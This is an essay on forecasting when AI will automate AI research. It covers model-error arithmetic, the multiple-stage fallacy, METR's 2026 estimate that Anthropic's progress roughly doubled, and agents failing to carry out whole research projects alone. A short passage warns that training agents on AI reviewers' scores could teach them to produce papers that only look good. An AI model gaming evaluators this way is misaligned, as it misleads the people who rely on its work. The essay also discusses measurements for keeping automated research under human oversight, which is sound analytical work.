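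The right comparison therefore depends on the milestone. For coding ability, forecasters should mainly rely on the recent AI record, which gives little support for adding extra time. A superhuman AI researcher has to be good at every part of research, so self-driving cars are a more relevant comparison. Data centres, power stations and laboratories are construction projects, so they will probably overrun as such projects usually do.

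Cotra suspects that many projects lasting months are really bundles of shorter tasks. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might complete projects of any size, with some agents managing others. But she doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly enough could itself be a two-month task. An unlisted obstacle could plausibly arise in dividing up the project, and the record of shorter tasks would not reveal it.

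There are also reasons to discount each record. Planners who want approval for a railway have a motive to make it look cheap, while independent AI forecasters don't need anyone to approve their dates. Errors in the recent AI forecasts are correlated, because one unexpectedly good method can make progress faster than predicted in hundreds of forecasts. These forecasts also cover only a few years. In the 1960s, leading AI researchers were badly wrong in expecting machines to match people within a generation.

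A forecaster's own record is more useful for correcting a forecast than the field's. The typical forecaster has underestimated the speed of progress, but the AI 2027 scenario overestimated it, since progress by August 2026 had been roughly 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario predicted. If the same ratio held for a new forecast of 24 months from the same group, it would actually take 27 to 34 months. Someone who already expects automated research in 2027 should not move the date earlier just because surveys from 2022 predicted dates that were too late.

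I would therefore not apply an overrun of 40% or more to a whole forecast of AI progress. I would instead take the project record as evidence that long delays are fairly common when many parts have to work together, which is a reason not to give a serious obstacle a weight close to zero.

### When the forecasting model is wrong

A forecast can also fail because its reasoning is flawed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

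P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

This is the scenario-weighting formula with a flawed argument in place of the obstacle. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flaw would mean a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, the second term adds one in a million to the chance of catastrophe. That makes the total about a thousand times higher than the report's figure.

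Ord and colleagues stress that a small chance of error matters mainly for extreme probabilities. It might only change a moderate probability from 10% to 10.001%. Timeline forecasts rarely give extreme probabilities, but the chance that their models are flawed is much higher than one in a thousand. Even simple calculations often go wrong. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors. Corrections to the time-horizon model behind AI 2027 moved Lifland's median by 27 months.

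Suppose a model gives a 95% chance of automated research by 2030, but the forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is seriously wrong. If it is, the forecaster would put the chance at 50%. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%, so the chance of a later arrival nearly triples, from 5% to 14%. If the model had given 50%, the overall chance would still be 50%.

Model error can also make an early arrival more likely. If the same model gives a 2% chance of arrival within six months, and the forecaster would otherwise say 10%, the overall chance rises to 3.6%. A serious unlisted obstacle can only delay arrival, so forecasters should estimate it separately from model error. Otherwise they may treat every doubt about the model as a reason for a later date.

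Ord and colleagues divide the possible errors into three kinds: an inadequate theory, a model that applies the theory poorly, and a mistake in the calculation. In a timeline forecast, the theory might be that time horizons measure how close AI is to doing research. The model would include the shape of the curve, and the calculation would be the computer code. If the theory has a 90% chance of being good enough, the model 80% and the calculation 95%, the whole forecast has a 68% chance of being good enough. Checking the code more carefully could raise this to 72% at most.

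A second, independent argument helps more. If two methods each have a 20% chance of being flawed and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 4%. But methods that all extend past trends, like those of the AI Futures Project, could share the same flaw, so the chance that all of them are flawed could be close to 20%.

### Multiplying many steps

It is also possible to allow too much for obstacles. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043, meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They listed ten things that had to happen and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

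| Requirement | Probability |
|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms | 60% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Much greater production of chips and power | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No derailment by AI-caused delay | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% |

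Multiplied together, these give 0.4%. The forecast was an entry in a contest whose judges had put the chance at roughly 10% to 45%.

Critics accused it of the multiple-stage fallacy, a term coined by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. His main example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. After Trump had passed four stages, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while the probability on prediction markets was 74%.

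Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes behind such forecasts. People don't adjust the probabilities of later stages enough to account for the success of earlier ones. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid probabilities near 100%, so a long enough list of stages makes almost any outcome look unlikely.

An invented example shows how much the first mistake can matter. AI research still has to overcome five obstacles, and progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Each obstacle has a 90% chance of being overcome in time if progress is fast and a 30% chance if it is slow. Each obstacle considered alone therefore has a 60% chance of being overcome, and multiplying these figures gives 8% for all five. The correct figure is the average of 0.9⁵ and 0.3⁵, about 30%. Once four obstacles have been overcome, progress is almost certainly fast, so the fifth has an 89% chance of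 being overcome too.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection. They agree that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but deny making either of the first two mistakes. They argue that their steps are general enough to cover many kinds of AI and that their probabilities are conditional. For example, the 46% for chips and power assumes a world already close to transformative AGI, and their estimate for today's world would be much lower.

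This is a good reply to the charge that they treated the steps as independent, but it doesn't fully defend the result. A critic noted that the 30% risk from war made sense if chip production stayed concentrated in Taiwan, but an earlier step had already assumed a huge expansion of production. They accepted that they might have relied too much on today's distribution of factories. The critic also pointed out that half the list is events that could derail progress, and none of it is events that could speed progress up, such as an international race or an investment boom. Adding three such events with a 5% chance each raised the total from 0.4% to more than 14%. They called this addition very reasonable.

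Breaking a forecast into steps is not a mistake in itself. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimates for a different question Yudkowsky had criticised, replied that his probabilities were conditional and asked for more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. A comment below Yudkowsky's post quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who said that the best forecasters used the method all the time. Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, but people find it hard to imagine a world in which nine difficult things have already gone well.

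Scenario weighting can reduce the problem because the forecaster deals with the common cause first, by deciding how likely fast progress is, and then estimates the obstacles within each scenario. But a forecaster who lists ten possible hidden obstacles and gives each an independent 10% chance of preventing the milestone would make the same error again, leaving only a 35% chance of success.

### What if no obstacle appears?

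The weight should change as evidence comes in. Imagine 100 possible futures, 40 of which contain a serious hidden obstacle. If such an obstacle exists, it has a 50% chance of having shown itself by now. If it has not, 20 of the 40 futures with an obstacle are ruled out. That leaves 80 futures, of which 20 contain one, so the weight falls from 40% to 25%. If d is the chance that an existing obstacle would have shown itself, the rule is

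new weight = w × (1 − d) / (w × (1 − d) + 1 − w)

In the invented forecast at the start of this section, this change would move the median about three and a half months earlier, from late August to mid-May 2028. The chance of no arrival by the end of 2030 would fall from 21% to 15%. (This keeps the dates within each scenario the same, although an obstacle that has stayed hidden until now might also cause its delay later.)

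The result depends heavily on d. If an obstacle had only a 10% chance of becoming visible by now, the weight falls from 40% to 37.5%. With a 90% chance, it falls to about 6%. If an obstacle limits research only after several others are removed, its d stays low until then, however long forecasters wait.

This helps explain why believers in fast progress and sceptics at Toner and colleagues' workshop could interpret the same evidence differently. For example, when AI struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, one side could blame limited intelligence and the other the software tools. When AI automates more tasks, a sceptic can reply that those tasks were unusually easy to define and check. A sceptic who always gives this reply is in effect setting d to zero, so no amount of progress can lower the weight.

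The remedy is to write down d, and what would count as a sign, before the evidence arrives. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests two possible signs against a serious obstacle: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. It argues that either one should make people revise the assumptions behind later dates. It doesn't say by how much, but a forecaster could work this out by estimating how likely each sign would be with and without a serious obstacle.

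A slowdown can also be a false alarm, since research sometimes slows for ordinary reasons. If a slowdown has a 50% chance of occurring with a serious obstacle and a 10% chance without one, seeing a slowdown raises the weight on a serious obstacle from 40% to 77%. Seeing none lowers it to 27%, a slightly smaller drop than before.

Forecasters should not count the same evidence twice. If no obstacle appears in a second, different test that also had a 50% chance of exposing an existing one, the weight falls again, from 25% to 14%. But if agents spend another six months on the same kind of work, an obstacle that only larger projects would expose is no more likely to appear, and the weight should stay at 25%. Likewise, a measured speed-up of AI research should lower the weight only to the extent that a serious obstacle would have prevented that speed-up.

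## What does today's speed-up of AI research show about obstacles ahead?

In autumn 2026, METR estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its AI models than before, and how much of the speed-up was due to AI. The result is weak evidence against obstacles that would appear only at higher speeds, or only once people stop guiding the work.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of access to the company. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people studied internal data on benchmarks, training, staff numbers and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models, as Brinsa explains in *Twice as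 Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain and said 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace would not have surprised them.

The main published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other analysis choices, such as the assumed spread of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

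The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One possible reason is that the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR guessed that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It had no decisive evidence for this, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had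 played a large part in late 2025.

Data from outside the company also mostly point to faster progress. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four measures of AI's abilities. The exception was a measure it built from WeirdML V2, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions, though it had too little early data to be sure. If that explanation is right, a research skill that nobody trains for could lag well behind the benchmarks.

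### No foreseeable bottlenecks?

METR also considered what might stop the acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), it found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could improve itself, quotes this claim as "no foreseeable bottlenecks". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement) adds that METR observed no strong diminishing returns.

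Neither wording excludes an unforeseen obstacle. Because of the one-year limit, a shortage of electricity or computing power that begins to slow research in 2028 would also be compatible with everything METR found.

Still, METR's judgement deserves more weight than an outsider's, because the team saw internal forecasts and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic redacted both, along with estimates of algorithmic progress and "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It said the details could help other developers go faster. Anthropic evidently has some bottlenecks, since it redacted details of them, so METR presumably meant that none was severe enough to prevent further acceleration.

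The redactions are a bigger problem here than for the estimate of the pace, which anyone can compare with public benchmark scores. Readers cannot tell whether METR examined, for example, the supply of computing power in 2027 and found it sufficient, or simply saw no sign of trouble.

### How the forecasts moved to 2027

The AI Futures Project published new forecasts five days after METR's report. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Speed-ups multiply, so 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.

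This was a big surprise, because less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4%. Kokotajlo had also been the most optimistic about the superhuman AI researcher, giving it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All the forecasters now expect it in 2027, provided there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

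They used several methods:

| Method | Forecast for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
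| Keep only the simulations that match today's speed-up | February 2027 |

The first four methods, like the August methods, extend trends, so they would miss an obstacle that has not yet slowed progress. For the last method, the group kept only the simulated futures from its existing model in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. The dates became later when the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026.

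Filtering simulations against new evidence makes sense if the model is sound. But when something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model itself may be wrong. The simulations that pass the filter then match today's speed-up, but possibly for the wrong reasons, and could be a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked into why their model had been too slow and reached no strong conclusions.

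The forecasts also depend heavily on METR's central estimate. At the low end of METR's range, progress is 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI causes 80% of that change, it contributes a factor of 1.23. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so this figure would have surprised few people. At the high end, progress is three times as fast, and the same 80% share would mean that AI contributes a factor of 2.4.

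Forecasters were right to move their dates earlier after such a large miss, but the speed-up should reduce their worry only about obstacles that would have prevented it.

### Davidson's feedback loop

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research completely, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until AI far exceeds human ability.

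AI progress can keep accelerating without more computing power only if better AI provides more research labour, that labour increases total research effort, and that effort produces better AI. Davidson concludes that the step from better AI to more labour is much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate gain in ability brought a large gain in labour. He also finds the step from effort to better AI slightly stronger, because part of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through training by trial and error.

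Computing power could limit the remaining step, from labour to total effort, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Davidson rejects a strong view of this bottleneck, which he says he has seen economists endorse, that research goes only as fast as its slowest-growing input. If that were true, extra labour should have made little difference, since growth in computing power had not sped up, but the pace of progress roughly doubled. He still finds it plausible that computing power will become the limit somewhat later, which he had always considered more likely than the strong view.

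Davidson raises a second possibility, that many algorithmic improvements work only in larger models. AI labour could then run out of discoveries to make until companies carried out bigger training runs. METR's claim about bottlenecks is some evidence against this. He expects fully automated AI research to make progress two to three times as fast even without continued acceleration.

His case against the strong view has a weak point. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a cause of the acceleration, but companies also need computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers have become faster has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for these experiments. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half.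 AI would then contribute a factor of at most 1.4 to a doubling.

If Tadepalli is right, the doubling is weak evidence about whether labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, because Anthropic supplied more of both. Tadepalli argues from the company's incentives, so quarterly figures for the computing power used in Anthropic's experiments would be a better way to decide between the two accounts.

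### The elasticity of substitution

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which people change the ratio of two inputs when their relative cost changes by 1%. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because people need one of each whatever the price. Butter and margarine have a high elasticity, because either can often replace the other.

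Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, applied this to coding at Anthropic. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa wanted to know how much more research that represents.

The analysis divides a researcher's output into code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and discussing results. Suppose coding used to take a share β of the researcher's time, and AI now makes it g times as fast but leaves the other work unchanged. If the researcher divides the day as productively as possible, total output rises by a factor of

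U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

When σ is zero, this is Amdahl's law, and research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If coding used to take half the day, a researcher with infinitely fast AI could spend the whole day on the other work and do twice as much of it, which would require only twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code is then impossible.

When σ is 1, the formula reduces to U = g^β, and the researcher keeps spending half the day on code. Eight times the code then means √8, or about 2.8 times, the research. Other values of σ give much the same answer:

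| σ | Coding speed-up needed for eight times the code | Time now spent coding | Rise in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The rise in research output hardly changes because researchers can get eight times the code in two ways. Either AI writes code extremely fast and they spend little time coding, or AI speeds up coding by less and they code for most of the day. Kwa considers the first case implausible when σ is below about 0.5, since Anthropic's engineers probably still spend more than 17% of their time coding.

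A line of code from AI may be worth less than one from a person, and people also use AI to write code they would never have written by hand. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers using AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task. If the same is true at Anthropic, useful code has risen about 4.4-fold. A version of the calculation that separates routine from important code then gives a rise in research output of 1.8 to 2.1 times. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions.

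σ barely affects today's estimate, but it matters a great deal for what happens next. If σ is 0.5, even infinitely fast coding would raise research output only fourfold, because the other work would hold it back, whereas if σ is 1 there is no ceiling. Two companies with different values of σ could therefore report the same gain today and have very different prospects.

### Labour and computing power

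The same reasoning applies to research labour and the computing power for experiments. Kwa cites Greenblatt's rule that research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. The elasticity of substitution (σ) in this rule is 1, so more labour always helps, but doubling the speed through labour alone takes 3.5 times as much labour.

Now suppose that σ is really 0.5, with the same weights. If the computing power stays on its old path and AI multiplies labour by L, the speed-up is

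1 / (0.55/L + 0.45)

which can never exceed 2.2. The table compares the two assumptions.

| Labour multiplied by | Speed-up if σ = 1 | Speed-up if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 12.6 | 2.2 |

A doubling of research speed could therefore mean that AI has multiplied labour by 3.5 and much faster progress is possible, or that AI has multiplied labour by ten and limited computing power has almost stopped further gains. To tell which, we need to know how much labour AI has added.

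Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts the increase in labour needed to double the overall pace of AI progress at about tenfold. AI's abilities depend on both training compute and algorithms, so algorithms alone would have to improve two to three times as fast to double that pace. If labour and experiments matter equally for finding better algorithms, labour has to grow by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the required increase to roughly tenfold by now.

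Informal polls at Anthropic seem consistent with this. In October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. But they voted with emoji reactions in a chat program, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

Cotra assumes a σ of 1 and attributes the high labour figure to discoveries getting harder, so the calculation has no ceiling. My simpler table leaves out that difficulty and the growth in training compute, and I attribute a similar figure to a shortage of computing power. Both accounts fit the data. For a given overall pace, a very high labour figure means that each unit of extra labour is achieving less, which weakens it as evidence for explosive progress.

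### Agents working alone

METR's assessment concerns a company where people still direct the research. In the two shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, agents had to do whole projects by themselves. They completed the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results.

Besides the project on detecting changed data, another studied the personas that language models can adopt and how to control them. Its paper scored 2 out of 6. The agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. It later compared the method with a rival given the same training budget, and the results overturned the paper's main claim. It used its extra day for a nine-hour test of a new method, which also failed.

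Kirgis and colleagues identified five kinds of failure. The agents misjudged what publishable research requires, responded uncreatively to design flaws, did not back out of dead ends, used their time and money badly, and drifted from their instructions. Nearly all of these failures recurred in the rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol, although that model found real-world data where the earlier agent had mostly used artificial changes.

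The graders saw some value in the work. The personas agent found that training a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not lead to wider misbehaviour, whereas training on a narrow set of harmful answers can. One grader considered this potentially interesting.

The design had two limitations besides the small sample and the unblinded grading. The agents had no option to report that they had failed, which may have led them to write more papers with negative results. The experiment also did not include Fable 5, the strongest model of the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

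Developers have released newer models since, including Claude Opus 5.5. Kirgis and colleagues plan more shadow evaluations with stronger models and a larger set of papers. They also mention that Ahmed and colleagues do similar work in the natural sciences, using published papers and graders who did not write them.

The best result for a newer model comes from *TasteVal*, where Opus 5.5 achieved a 2.3-fold advantage over human experts. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that models' efficiency at choosing experiments had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the trend was steady, models matched the best human attempts about three and a half months before Opus 5.5, around the time Kirgis and colleagues ran their agents. The two results may therefore differ more because of the kind of work than because of the age of the models.

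The agents in the shadow evaluations did not have the scores that *TasteVal* provided, so they had to decide for themselves whether a small test was good enough to reject an idea and when to start again.

Developers may be able to close this gap quickly if AI reviewers can recognise good research as well as bad, because developers could then train agents by trial and error, using the reviewers' verdicts as a score. Otherwise, this training could teach agents to write papers that only look good, and judgement would remain an obstacle for longer.

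### Do the findings conflict?

These studies mostly measure different work. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks at a company where people choose the directions and AI carries out much of the work. Kirgis and colleagues measured agents that had to choose the directions and carry out the work themselves. By Amdahl's law, AI that does nine-tenths of the work almost instantly but lacks the judgement for the rest could make researchers ten times as productive and still fail at every project it attempts alone.

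According to Bot Mutiny, METR found in its interviews that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. But researchers described "signs of life" that suggested such contributions could come soon.

The evidence on research taste conflicts, though. In the simulations that Lifland and colleagues kept because they matched today's speed-up, AI typically equalled a median human researcher in research taste by September 2026. But a couple of months before that, papers by the models Kirgis and colleagues could test scored 1 and 2 out of 6. Unreleased models may be much better than those, or taste in choosing experiments may differ from taste in judging a whole project. The speed-up may also have come from something other than taste, in which case the simulations match it for the wrong reason.

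This matters for the forecast of 2027 because a superhuman AI researcher needs excellent taste in every part of the job. Fast progress on scored tasks would produce such a researcher only if the skill carries over to work without a score. Otherwise, AI research could continue at twice its old pace or more while companies still depended on people to decide what is worth doing. The need for that judgement was on lists of obstacles years ago, but people will have more to judge as AI produces more results, and this increase has barely begun to show.

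### Measurements that would reveal a new bottleneck

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that most benchmarks cover software engineering and neglect other parts of research, such as deciding which ideas to pursue. They propose a set of further measurements to track how far companies have automated AI research and whether people can still oversee it. Several of these could also provide early signs of a bottleneck:

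| Measurement | Possible sign of a new bottleneck |
|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | One activity, such as checking AI's work, takes up more and more of the week |
| How companies divide their computing power | Experiments need a fast-growing share to keep progress steady |
| Number of researchers | A company keeps hiring for one kind of work while AI takes over the rest |
| Share of research spending that goes on equipment rather than people | The share rises quickly but progress does not |
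| Trials comparing people and AI on research tasks | AI stops improving on one kind of task |
| Later checks of how well people reviewed AI's work | Reviewers miss more errors as AI produces more |

The signs in the right-hand column are my own suggestions. None is conclusive alone, since a company might hire more people just because it has more money. Chan and colleagues also recommend combining the measurements.

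How researchers spend their time may be the most informative evidence. Under Kwa's assumptions, researchers who produce eight times as much code spend 17% of their day coding if σ is 0.5 and 83% if σ is 2. A simple time survey at Anthropic would therefore be a good indicator of whether faster coding will soon hit a limit, and what researchers do with the rest of their day would show where that limit is.

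Asking staff how much AI helps them is easier but less reliable. Anthropic used a staff survey as evidence in its February 2026 risk report, and METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size, wording and coarse answer options. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no, and recommended adding evidence that would give earlier warning.

Benchmarks are becoming less useful too. Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum score on many of them, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. When scores approach their maximum, progress appears to slow even if it hasn't, so a forecaster could mistake the limit of the test for a bottleneck. Repeated shadow evaluations would avoid this, because researchers keep producing new unpublished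 papers, but each evaluation takes experts days to grade.

Early warnings also have to reach people quickly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. This might get around companies' reluctance to share such figures with competitors.

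The most direct test for a shortage of computing power would compare two of these figures over time. If AI has multiplied labour by ten and this doubles to twenty, research should go about 46% faster with a σ of 1, but only about 6% faster with a σ of 0.5. Anthropic's staff say their speed-up grew from 4 in March 2026 to 12 in October, and at that rate the doubling would take less than five months. Forecasters who record their predictions now could find out in 2027 whether the limit Davidson considers plausible has begun to slow research.
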